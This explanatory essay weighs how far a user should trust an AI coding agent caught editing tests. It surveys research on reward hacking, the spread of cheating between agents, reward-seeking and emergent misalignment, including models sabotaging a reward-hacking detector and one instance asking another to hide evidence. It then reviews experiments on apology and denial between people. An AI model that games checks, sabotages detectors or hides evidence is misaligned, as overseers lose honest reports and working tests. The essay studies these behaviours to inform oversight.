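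An audit by Luo and colleagues gives some evidence about which treatment is more accurate. They checked 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks for "unearned passes", in which the agent got full marks without doing the intended task. They counted a pass as gaming only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a specific bypass that affected its grade, or was meant to. In a comparison of 49 software repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed, they found that it had gamed 36. The next version, Fable 5.1, gamed far less and failed 13 of the 49 tasks, including 12 that Fable 5 had gamed.

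That fits the stricter treatment, in which a gamed pass hides a task the model could not do. The comparison between two OpenAI models suggests otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol gamed 71 of the 104 tasks in its comparison, while the later GPT-6 Astra gamed none and still passed 96. The later model could evidently do most of the work honestly, though this doesn't prove that the earlier one could. Luo and colleagues warn that access to the internet and to project histories differed between the runs, so the models may not have had the same opportunities to cheat.

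The user need not discount every pass equally. Gui found that attempts to find the answer were rare on easy problems and that more models tended to make them on harder ones. Her agent's passes on routine jobs are therefore probably sound. Its passes on hard jobs are the most doubtful, though they were her best evidence of what the agent could do. If she can't recheck all 98, she should start with the hardest jobs and those where the agent could edit the tests.

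### Why one dishonest act seems to tell so much

People intuitively make a similar distinction about one another. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (Brown and Trafimow, 2017) describes an explanation that the psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed in 1979. For traits such as honesty, observers expect more varied behaviour from people who lack the trait than from people who have it. They expect a dishonest person to act honestly often, because it pays or because nothing tempts her to cheat, but they don't expect an honest person to cheat. They therefore judge someone dishonest after one act of cheating, but learn little from one honest act, since either kind of person could have done it.

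The pattern reverses for ability. Only a good basketball player can slam-dunk, so one dunk establishes the skill. A miss proves little, since even Michael Jordan missed sometimes. Reeder and Brewer called such traits "hierarchically restrictive" because one end of the scale restricts what a person can or will do more than the other end does.

*You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a later experiment in which Reeder and others asked people what someone would try to do if offered a reward. Participants thought a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly. They also thought a very intelligent person could act like a very unintelligent one, but not the reverse.

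The worked example has the same asymmetry. A finding of gaming raises the odds that the agent is disposed to game by a factor of 60. A clean run is one where gaming was possible and a reviewer looked for it but found none. Its probability is 0.70 if the agent is disposed to game and 0.995 if it is honest, so it multiplies the odds by only about 0.7. That would have lowered the original 5% probability to 3.6%. Restoring trust therefore takes many clean runs, and the number depends on the same ratio.

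Gaming also makes success weaker evidence of ability. Passing a hard task is strong evidence of skill only if an unskilled agent could not have passed it, and an unskilled agent can pass by editing the tests.

The psychological evidence is more mixed than the theory suggests. Rusconi and colleagues studied moderate traits and behaviour, which are more common in daily life than great honesty or outright fraud. Their participants thought a fair person was more likely to sometimes behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly. If so, a minor lapse is weaker evidence about character than a serious one. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* reports little evidence of the proposed asymmetries. These studies also describe how people judge, and people can judge badly. For example, the theory itself holds that observers give little weight to the situation once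 they have seen a dishonest act.

### When the asymmetry is justified for AI systems

One case of gaming justifies a large drop in trust if an honest system would almost never have done the same thing in the same situation. There is some evidence that gaming is often not accidental. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on fresh data. The agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. For six of the seven agents, a judging model found signs that the agent had recognised the problem with what it was doing in at least 88% of the clear cases.

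Good behaviour may prove even less about an AI system than about a person. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, compares models that do what their developers want with models that do whatever the grading program rewards. The two behave alike in normal training, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained copies of a model on invented documents that made different claims about what the grader rewards. In one test, a late training version of OpenAI's o3 promised a supervisor not to edit a file, then found that the task required editing it. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026) reports that the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty.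 However many promises the model kept in the second case, they would have given little warning of how it behaved in the first.

The same experiment is also a reason for caution, because the model's conduct depended so heavily on its circumstances. Current models are often dishonest in some situations and not in others, whereas Reeder and Brewer's observers could ignore the situation because they assumed that a dishonest person is dishonest more or less everywhere. Fable 5 gamed 73% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in the comparison but 1.5% of those on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Luo and colleagues also cite an earlier METR finding that o3 gamed 30.4% of runs on one set of research tasks and 0.7% on another. One possible reason is that o3 could see the scoring program in the first set.

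Stricter prompts can also reduce cheating, but not in every model. Kouremetis reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% with his strictest instructions, yet four of the 22 models cheated more under them. In tests by Prasad and colleagues, a rule against invalid shortcuts lowered the average rate of taking them by only about 6 percentage points. The rate fell by 24 points for GPT-5.4 but rose by 8 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

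The same agents took the shortcut on some runs and not on others with the same structure, which Prasad and colleagues describe as "a stochastic tendency". An agent that games its instructions 30% of the time still leaves the shortcut alone on most runs, so one honest repair is only weak evidence that an agent lacks this tendency.

A badly made task weakens the evidence most. In *EvilGenie*, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote the expected answers directly into its program in 0.7% of runs on the clear problems, but on four of the nine ambiguous ones. Some of the ambiguous problems had tests that accepted only an arbitrary one of several valid answers, so an agent could hardly pass them any other way. Suppose that on such a task an agent disposed to game does so 60% of the time, and an otherwise honest agent 44%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, and one finding of gaming raises a 5% prior that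 the agent is so disposed to less than 7%.

In the delivery-date tests, by contrast, the expected dates were correct and the agent could have reported that it was stuck. The large update is therefore reasonable, as long as the user doesn't treat it as a judgment of the agent's honesty in general. The 76% is the probability that the agent is disposed to game weakly checked tasks of this kind, under instructions like hers.

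## Which other tasks, copies and versions should lose trust too

The 76% applies to one agent on one kind of task, but the user probably relies on the same model elsewhere. It may write her customer letters, a second copy may be working on her invoicing program, and the developer will probably release a new version within months. She has to decide which of these to trust less.

After the holiday mistake, it would be fairly easy to decide which other work to trust less. Every copy of the model is likely to misunderstand holidays the same way, so she should check the dates in the invoicing program too. She has no new reason to worry about the letters, unless they mention delivery dates.

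The distrust caused by the edited tests is harder to limit to one kind of task. The model didn't need to know anything about dates to edit them, and most kinds of work offer some way to pass a check without doing the job. How far the problem extends depends on what the model learned in training. It may have learned only a trick with test files, a habit of doing whatever gets a high score, or even a general readiness to break rules.

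### Other copies of the same model

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. The copies differ only in their instructions, what they have read so far, and chance. The user should therefore distrust every copy on similar jobs as much as the one she caught. In Anthropic's account of the AISI exercise, the same model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions in nine runs and took none in 34 others.

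Starting a new session may still help a little, because the old one contains a record of the gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games and found that once a model had cheated, it tended to cheat again in later games if it kept its memory between them.

### Other kinds of task

Gaming rates differ a lot even between similar tasks. In the data-modelling tests by Prasad and colleagues, agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of cases on one family of tasks, where the training and test data overlapped, but in only 16.3% on another, where the data contained nothing to learn. Part of that difference comes from how gaming was defined. Agents on the second family often read the test answers, but the judges counted this as gaming only if the submitted solution used them.

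Training a model to game one kind of task can make it game quite different tasks more often. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training a model to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

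IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* similarly reports that after learning one exploit, models often used others or discovered them faster. The researchers built four training games with loopholes, including one in which the model graded its own answers and auditors rarely checked.

Learning some exploits may increase a model's skill at using others more than its inclination to use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports on models that the research group trained on one set of exploits and tested on exploits they had not seen. Qwen models used the new exploits more often only when explicitly asked to, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so whether or not anyone asked.

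### From gaming to worse conduct

The most worrying evidence comes from an Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either through invented documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious actors and pretending to share its developer's aims. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

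Preventing the model from cheating, making its safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting each reduced the spread of misconduct. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it does not learn to associate cheating with being a bad assistant. This reduced the wider misconduct by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated almost all the time.

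Some of these fixes may hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% that involved fish were poisonous and the rest were normal. The model never gave a harmful or malicious answer when they said they were bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

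Training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when it was asked to format its answers as a piece of code. After inoculation prompting, prompts resembling the original one could also trigger misbehaviour, although less of it remained when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. A user who wants to know whether her agent is safe would therefore learn more from testing it on work similar to the work it gamed than from asking it general questions about honesty.

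When researchers tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with openly available models, the models reliably learned to cheat, but only some went on to misbehave more widely. Two large models trained on a varied set of cheats began cheating frequently but showed almost no other misconduct, even though one of them often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

These experiments also concern the effects of training a model on cheating, not of catching it cheating. An agent caught editing tests may have been rewarded for such edits in training, but its developer may also have used some of the measures that limit the spread. The user should consider sabotage a little more likely than before, but one edited test file is not enough to make it probable.

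### Models that work for the grader

Reward-seeking is broader than a trick with test files but narrower than a general readiness to break rules. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines it as the degree to which a model tracks its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a scoring program in training, an evaluator in a test, or a monitor in ordinary use.

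In the test of o3's promises, the invented documents also gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. If R is how often a copy of the model broke its promise after training on one set of documents, the gap between the two sets is:

gap = R(grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty) − R(grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing)

The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. A model that reads only about the grader's preferences may conclude that users share them, and so follow the grader to please the users.

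The gap was 78 percentage points (87% − 9%) for the late training version of o3, but only 16 points (40% − 24%) for an earlier version from the same training run. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. The gap also grew from the earlier version to the late one on a second task, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, and even for trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code.

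The study also links reward-seeking to gaming. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On a question of coding style, the original GPT-OSS-120B shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, while the version that gamed shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so GPT-OSS-120B seems to have learned something broader than how to edit test files. The smaller rise in Kimi K2.5 shows that a model can learn to game without becoming much of a reward-seeker.

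The o3 versions had received no safety training, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. The researchers also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, not as a general trait.

If the user's agent is a reward-seeker, she should worry about any job where the agent can see what earns a good score. For example, her customer letters would be at some risk if she ranked them by satisfaction ratings. The agent has less reason to game an unscored job, but she can't assume that job is safe, because a model that has learned to follow a grader may behave unpredictably without one.

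### The company an agent works in

An agent that rarely games its instructions when working alone may do so constantly after seeing another agent get away with it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task.

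When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, where the system marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Later agents were influenced by the cheat they saw as well as by its label. When an AI reviewer decided what to accept, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat signals that cheating is allowed, and that even a rejected one shows agents how to pass a test that honest code fails.

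Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than after. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

The effect also carried over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated on it after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. This drop is a better reason to start a new session than the evidence from text games.

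In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that small models trained to cheat could lead much stronger models to cheat too. They showed each target model five passing programs that a cheating agent had written for other tasks. Many of these programs included a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. On hard tasks, the cheating sometimes continued down a chain of agents after the original cheater had left. In one chain, it became more common as the code accumulated more persuasive justifications for the cheat.

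After the edited tests, the user should therefore find out which other agents have read the gamed code or the record that marked it as a success. She should correct that record, and preferably remove the code, before another agent builds on it. She can use a second copy of the model as a reviewer, since Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat even though it was the same model as the agents it judged. But she should not let the first agent instruct the reviewer. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told it about incidents that included attempts to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

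### What impossible tests say about ordinary work

Every problem in Vaid's experiments had a faulty test, so an honest agent could never get full marks. Most real tasks have an honest solution, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often agents in real teams cheat after seeing a cheat.

Small changes to the setting also made a large difference. When single agents read one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without that sentence. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled accepted, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

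Gaming learned in training can be just as narrow. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models learned to cheat nearly 100% of the time while their training prompt included a sentence hinting at the loophole. When the researchers removed the sentence, the cheating almost disappeared.

AISI likewise ran its cybersecurity exercise under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled. Evaluations like these show what a model may do when it is stuck or has a tempting shortcut, but not how often either situation arises in ordinary use. They are still relevant to hard jobs, where agents get stuck, and to projects whose tests contain mistakes.

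This objection applies to using rates from published tests, but it doesn't excuse the delivery-date agent, which gamed a real job that could have been done honestly.

### Later versions and the developer's other models

A new version often inherits much of the old one's training, so the user should not assume that it has fixed the problem. Gaming can also spread through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. IBM Research found that a student model trained on the outputs of a cheating teacher cheated more. The user should also be wary of smaller, cheaper models distilled from the one she caught.

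But gaming sometimes falls sharply between versions, as it did from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5 in the replays of the AISI incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this improvement. METR similarly said it might become more concerned if the successors to GPT-5.6 Sol showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. Trust in a new version should depend on that version's own record.

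One model's cheating is weak evidence about the same developer's other models. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 copied the configuration-file cheat in 73.6% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 15.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 copied it in 0.2%. Vaid found that the two companies ranked the other way round. All the OpenAI models he tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Hu and colleagues add that copying a cheat takes skill as well as willingness, so a low rate may only mean that the model was too weak to do it.

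The AISI exercise is also better evidence about one model than about a company. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* notes that Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19 attempted attacks. But failures in different models can share a cause. Anthropic's own four incidents involved four different models, and all occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. When related models fail in the same environment, an overseer should examine the environment as well as the models.

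### How wide to draw the circle

Users should generally trust every copy of the model less on tasks with a similar shortcut, and trust the agent somewhat less on other tasks where it could pass a check without doing the work. They should also trust any agent less if it has used the gamed work as an example. They need separate evidence to extend distrust further.

She can make "in part" more precise. Let t be the probability that what she learned about the delivery program also holds for another job. If it holds, the probability that the agent is disposed to game that job is 76%. If it doesn't, the probability is still the original 5%. Combining the two gives:

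P = t × 76% + (1 − t) × 5%

The table uses illustrative values of t and assumes, as before, that an agent disposed to game a job does so 30% of the time.

| Other work by the same model | t | Probability that it is disposed to game | Expected gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy, on a similar program with editable tests | 100% | 76% | 23% |
| A different coding job with a weak check | 50% | 40% | 12% |
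| Customer letters that nobody scores | 10% | 12% | 4% |

For a different model, including a new version, she should start from that model's own published rates and adjust them if it shares training or an environment with the one she caught.

Evidence about the cause can limit which other tasks, copies and versions should lose trust. If the agent edits the tests only when an old comment says the dates are wrong, the problem is mostly confined to projects with misleading comments. Clean runs on other jobs are also a reason to limit the loss of trust, provided those jobs use similar tools and wording and leave a similar shortcut open. A good score on a general honesty test should count for much less, given what Dubiński and colleagues found. The loss of trust should extend further if the agent concealed its edits, or if it games a job that has little in common with the first.

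Locking the test files or adding hidden tests makes one job safer but doesn't show that the agent has changed, so the same set of other tasks, copies and versions should still lose trust.

An overseer with records can also search them directly for gaming, as Anthropic searched its transcripts for security incidents. Its July search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the fourth incident, which involved Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside security testing, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The user can do something similar by listing the files the model changed in each recent job and opening every test file on the list.

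## What restores trust between people: experiments on apology, denial and silence

While the user is checking the agent's other work, the agent may apologise for editing the tests, deny doing anything wrong, or blame the old comment in the test file. Psychologists have studied how responses like these affect trust between people. An apology tends to restore more trust when people attribute the failure to a lack of ability, and a denial when they attribute it to a lack of integrity, although much depends on what they find out afterwards.

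### An accusation in a job interview

Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether an accused person should apologise or deny. In a simulated debate, a politician accused of misconduct won more votes by denying it. In games, an apology restored cooperation better than a denial did. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on what the accusation was about.

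In one experiment, 200 business students imagined that they were hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a video of an interview with one applicant. The recruiter says that people at the applicant's last firm accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In half of the videos, they said she did it because she didn't know the tax rules well enough. In the other half, they said she did it on purpose. The recruiter has no proof either way.

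The applicant then gives one of two answers, and the rest of the footage is the same. In the apology, she accepts responsibility, says she is sorry and says it won't happen again. In the denial, she says she wasn't responsible, blames office politics for the story and says the firm would have nothing to worry about.

The students rated her competence and integrity on seven-point scales. They also rated how likely they would be to hire her, how much responsibility they would give her, and how willing they would be to put themselves at risk, for instance by handing her a critical task they couldn't monitor.

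The accusation alone did a lot of damage. A separate group of 71 students rated the applicant just before and just after it, without hearing her answer. Her average integrity rating fell from 5.11 to 2.14 when she was accused of dishonesty, and her average competence rating fell from 5.64 to 2.68 when she was accused of incompetence. The table shows two of the ratings from the main study, taken after she had answered.

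| Accusation | Answer | Integrity | Likelihood of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Incompetence | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Dishonesty | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

These results support denying dishonesty more strongly than they support apologising for incompetence. The students rated an applicant who denied dishonesty higher on integrity, hiring and responsibility than one who apologised for it. An applicant who apologised for incompetence scored a full point higher on integrity than one who denied it, but only a third of a point higher on hiring, and the students gave both the same responsibility. Neither answer fully repaired trust. For example, the likelihood of hiring the applicant was 5.28 before the accusation of incompetence and lower after either answer.

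### When the truth comes out

In a second study, 444 students watched the same videos and then read a memo from the firm's personnel department before rating the applicant. The memo reported that the state accountancy board had investigated her and found her either guilty or innocent.

| Accusation | Answer | Integrity if guilty | Integrity if innocent | Hiring if guilty | Hiring if innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
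| Incompetence | Apology | 4.60 | 5.34 | 4.21 | 5.20 |
| Incompetence | Denial | 2.62 | 5.07 | 2.85 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty | Apology | 2.63 | 3.39 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Dishonesty | Denial | 2.72 | 5.30 | 2.82 | 5.67 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the original pattern still holds once the truth is known, because it held on four of the five measures when they averaged over guilt and innocence. But nearly all of the advantage of denying dishonesty came from applicants who were telling the truth. Among applicants guilty of dishonesty, those who had denied it scored almost the same for integrity as those who had apologised, and much worse on hiring.

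The same figures also worried the researchers, because on most measures a guilty applicant who had lied about her dishonesty fared little worse than one who had confessed. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and suggest that managers may need to reward honesty deliberately. Hiring, the measure closest to an actual decision, is a large exception. Innocent applicants who had apologised for dishonesty also did badly, perhaps because their apology now looked like a lie.

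The two studies together give a rough idea of how far the students believed a denial they couldn't check. An applicant who denied dishonesty scored 4.39 for integrity with no ruling, 5.30 if the board cleared her and 2.72 if it found her guilty. Suppose the first figure is an average of the other two, where p is the probability the students gave to her innocence:

4.39 = p × 5.30 + (1 − p) × 2.72

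This gives p ≈ 0.65, and the same calculation for incompetence gives 0.67. The students seem to have put the chance that a stranger was telling the truth at about two in three, when they had only her word against hearsay. The estimate is crude, because different students took part in the two studies and ratings may not average so simply. An apology for dishonesty left much less doubt. The rating was 2.73 with no ruling and 2.63 after a finding of guilt, so the students learned almost nothing new from the board's decision.

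A user who has found the changed dates in the test file is like the students who read a guilty ruling. The results without a ruling apply better to a user who has only heard a rumour that her agent tampers with tests.

### Why apology and denial work differently

Someone who apologises admits guilt and usually promises to do better, while someone who denies an accusation may escape blame but gives no sign that she will change. Which response restores more trust depends on how much the listener cares about the admission of guilt compared with the promise.

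Kim and colleagues explain the difference using Reeder and Brewer's asymmetry, in which one dishonest act reveals more about a person's honesty than one failure reveals about her skill. If the applicant admits that she misunderstood the tax rules, she admits a mistake that good accountants also make. Her promise outweighs this admission because she can learn the rules, and future returns can show that she has.

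If she admits that she falsified the return, listeners take this as good evidence that she is dishonest. Her promise to behave does little to change their minds, because a dishonest person could make the same promise just as easily and keep it while someone was watching. In this case the admission hurts her more than the promise helps, so she does better to dispute the accusation if people might believe her.

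The evidence supports the claim about integrity well. In the first study, differences in perceived integrity statistically accounted for the effect of the applicant's answer on hiring and responsibility. Iwai and Carvalho offer a similar explanation in *Denials and apologies*, based on two experiments with 465 participants. They argue that denials repair trust after an integrity violation by making people hold the accused less responsible, which protects their view of her integrity.

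The part about competence has weaker support. If an apology works by making people expect better work, it should raise the applicant's rating for competence. But that rating was almost the same after an apology for incompetence (4.56) as after a denial (4.46). The apology instead raised her rating for integrity, which had fallen to 3.51 after the accusation in the separate group and was 5.32 after the apology in the main study, exactly what it had been before the accusation. Perhaps this is because people see admitting a mistake as honest, whatever it shows about the person's skill.

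### Blaming the circumstances

An apology can also shift some of the blame, as when the applicant says she is sorry but had been misinformed. Kim, Dirks and colleagues tested this in *When More Blame is Better than Less* (2006), using 189 college students and the same story of the accountant and the tax return. The applicant regained more trust by taking all the blame when she was accused of incompetence, but by shifting some of it to outside causes when she was accused of dishonesty.

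This result is awkward because people are least likely to believe an excuse when the accused most needs one. Kim, Dirks and colleagues suggest that admitted dishonesty damages trust so badly that even a doubtful excuse may be worth making. In this experiment, taking full responsibility for dishonesty left the accused less trusted than making an excuse did, though it may be the more admirable response.

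### Saying nothing

Lawyers often advise people to stay silent after an accusation. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) studied what they call reticence, in which the accused explains that she can't or won't say whether the accusation is true. They showed the interview to 102 graduate business students and added a version in which the applicant says the matter is complex and should stay between her and her old firm.

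In their second experiment, 241 students in Singapore watched television news clips and read a newspaper article about an invented company. The chief executive asks his employees to accept a pay cut averaging 10% and promises to give up shares worth about a tenth of his own pay. The employees agree, partly because of his promise. A month later, anonymous sources say he received the shares anyway, because his contract didn't allow the company to take them back. Depending on the version, the sources say that he knew this when he made the promise or that he didn't. He then admits the payment and expresses regret, denies the payment, or declines to comment for legal reasons.

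The table gives the ratings for integrity, again on seven-point scales.

| Accused person | Accusation | Apology | Denial | Reticence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | Incompetence | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Job applicant | Dishonesty | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Chief executive | Incompetence | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| Chief executive | Dishonesty | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

Reticence never earned the highest rating. After an accusation of incompetence, it did no better than denial, presumably because neither answer suggests that the person will improve. The results for dishonesty are less clear. The reticent applicant did worse than the one who denied the accusation but better than the one who apologised. For the chief executive, the gap between reticence and denial was small enough to be chance, and the students were equally willing to put themselves at risk with him after either answer.

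Ferrin and colleagues use the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's research on how people form beliefs to explain why silence is bad for trust. Gilbert found that people tend to accept a statement when they first take it in, and reject it later only if they have the attention and the motive to do so. Someone who hears an accusation therefore starts by believing it, and a refusal to comment, unlike a denial, gives her no reason to reconsider. This would also explain why unproven hearsay lowered trust so sharply in the interview experiments.

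The students penalised the chief executive's silence even though they didn't find it improper. They gave it a median rating of 4.33 out of 7 for legitimacy and appropriateness, slightly above the midpoint. A refusal to comment also gives no information about guilt, at least when the guilty and the innocent both have good reasons to refuse.

### Promises, lies and repeated dealings

In all of these experiments, people judged a character who had done nothing to them. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) instead gave 262 participants a partner who cost them money. In each of seven rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If she passed it, it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. One round, drawn at random at the end, determined her actual payment.

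The partner was really a script. It returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the others, and participants saw what it would have returned even when they kept their money. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants also received a handwritten note falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, the partner sent a promise to return $9 every time, an apology for taking so much, both, or neither. No messages were allowed after that.

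To separate how quickly trust returned from how far it returned, the researchers fitted a curve to the participants' choices. For rounds 3 to 6, it has the form:

log-odds of passing in round r = a + A − B × e^(−d(r − 3))

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that a participant passes the money. The term a is her general readiness to trust. A is the level that trust approaches after many rounds of good behaviour, B is how far below that level trust starts in round 3, and d is how quickly the gap closes. If a message raises trust in round 3 without changing A, it helps only for a while.

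Among participants who had received no lies, the promise raised the share who passed their money in round 3 by an estimated 58 percentage points. The advantage then shrank to 35 points, 15 and finally 7, and the last difference could be due to chance. By then, participants who had received no promise had seen the partner return $9 several times, which reassured them about as much as the promise had reassured the others.

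Lies did more lasting harm. Among participants who received no later promise or apology, those who had been lied to were 36 points less likely to pass their money in round 6 than those who had not, although the partner had treated both groups identically since round 3. The lies also cut the promise's effect in round 3 from 58 points to about 7. Four rounds of recovery are too few to establish Schweitzer and colleagues' conclusion that trust never fully recovers from deception. Their long-run estimate, a loss of 37 points, extrapolates beyond the data and has a standard error of 17 points.

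The apology by itself made no significant difference, either immediately or later. The partner admitted having "really screwed up" and said sorry, but offered no explanation or compensation. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that the apology in the 2004 interview included a promise that the incident wouldn't happen again, which may explain much of its effect. The promise can't be the whole explanation, because the chief executive in the Singapore experiment promised nothing, and his apology for an honest mistake still earned him a higher integrity rating than a denial did. But the students in that experiment were reading about a stranger, and none of them stood to lose money by trusting him.

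This experiment is probably the most useful of the group for someone deciding whether to rely on a partner again. It measured what people did with money at stake, and the partner's later conduct restored more trust than anything the partner said. However, participants could watch the partner behave well without risking anything, and few people have that advantage. In ordinary life, someone who stops relying on a person often stops learning how that person would behave.

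### Companies accused of wrongdoing

Advice to companies in trouble generally favours openness, and most earlier experiments found that apologies helped a company's image more than denials did. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, noted that those experiments mostly concerned accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products. People may blame an accident on incompetence, and the company can hardly deny that it happened.

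They therefore tested deliberate wrongdoing. At Lund University, 282 students read two newspaper articles about an invented Swedish energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials to win contracts. Some students saw weak evidence: investigations were continuing and the supposed recipients denied everything. Others saw evidence that included a still from hidden-camera footage of an official taking a bribe from one of the executives. The company then either apologised or denied the accusation completely.

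The researchers expected a denial to restore more trust than an apology when the evidence was weak, but to fail when the evidence was strong because it would look like a second deception. The denial did restore more trust with weak evidence. With strong evidence, it still improved the company's perceived integrity and benevolence more than the apology did, and it matched the apology on perceived ability and on the students' willingness to trust the company.

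This appears to conflict with the interview experiment, where denying dishonesty lost its advantage after a finding of guilt. Fuoli and colleagues describe two differences. The accountancy board's ruling was conclusive and came after the applicant had answered, so the students could compare her answer with the ruling. The company made its statement while the case was still open, and even strong evidence left some room for doubt. A denial may therefore work until the facts are settled, and companies often have to make their first statement before then.

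An experiment with 368 people suggests why apologies after ethical failures have such mixed results. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* (Brühl, Basel and Kury, 2018) compared an organisation's apology with an excuse and with a refusal to accept the accusation. People found the apology more credible, which raised their trust, but they also held the organisation more responsible after it, which lowered their trust. An apology could therefore raise or lower trust overall, depending on which effect was larger. That may vary with how much people already know, since an admission reveals less to people who are already certain who was responsible.

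### Whether trust should have risen

The evidence that apologies help people forgive is stronger than the evidence that apologies restore trust. The two are different, because someone can forgive an accountant and still not trust her with another tax return. *Revisiting the Power of Apology* (2025), a meta-analysis of 87 articles, found that apologies promoted forgiveness and reduced reactions such as aggression and revenge.

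Apologies may also become less satisfying when people hear many of them. Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which researchers reminded participants how many prominent people and institutions had apologised recently. The participants became more likely to expect an apology and less likely to find one satisfying.

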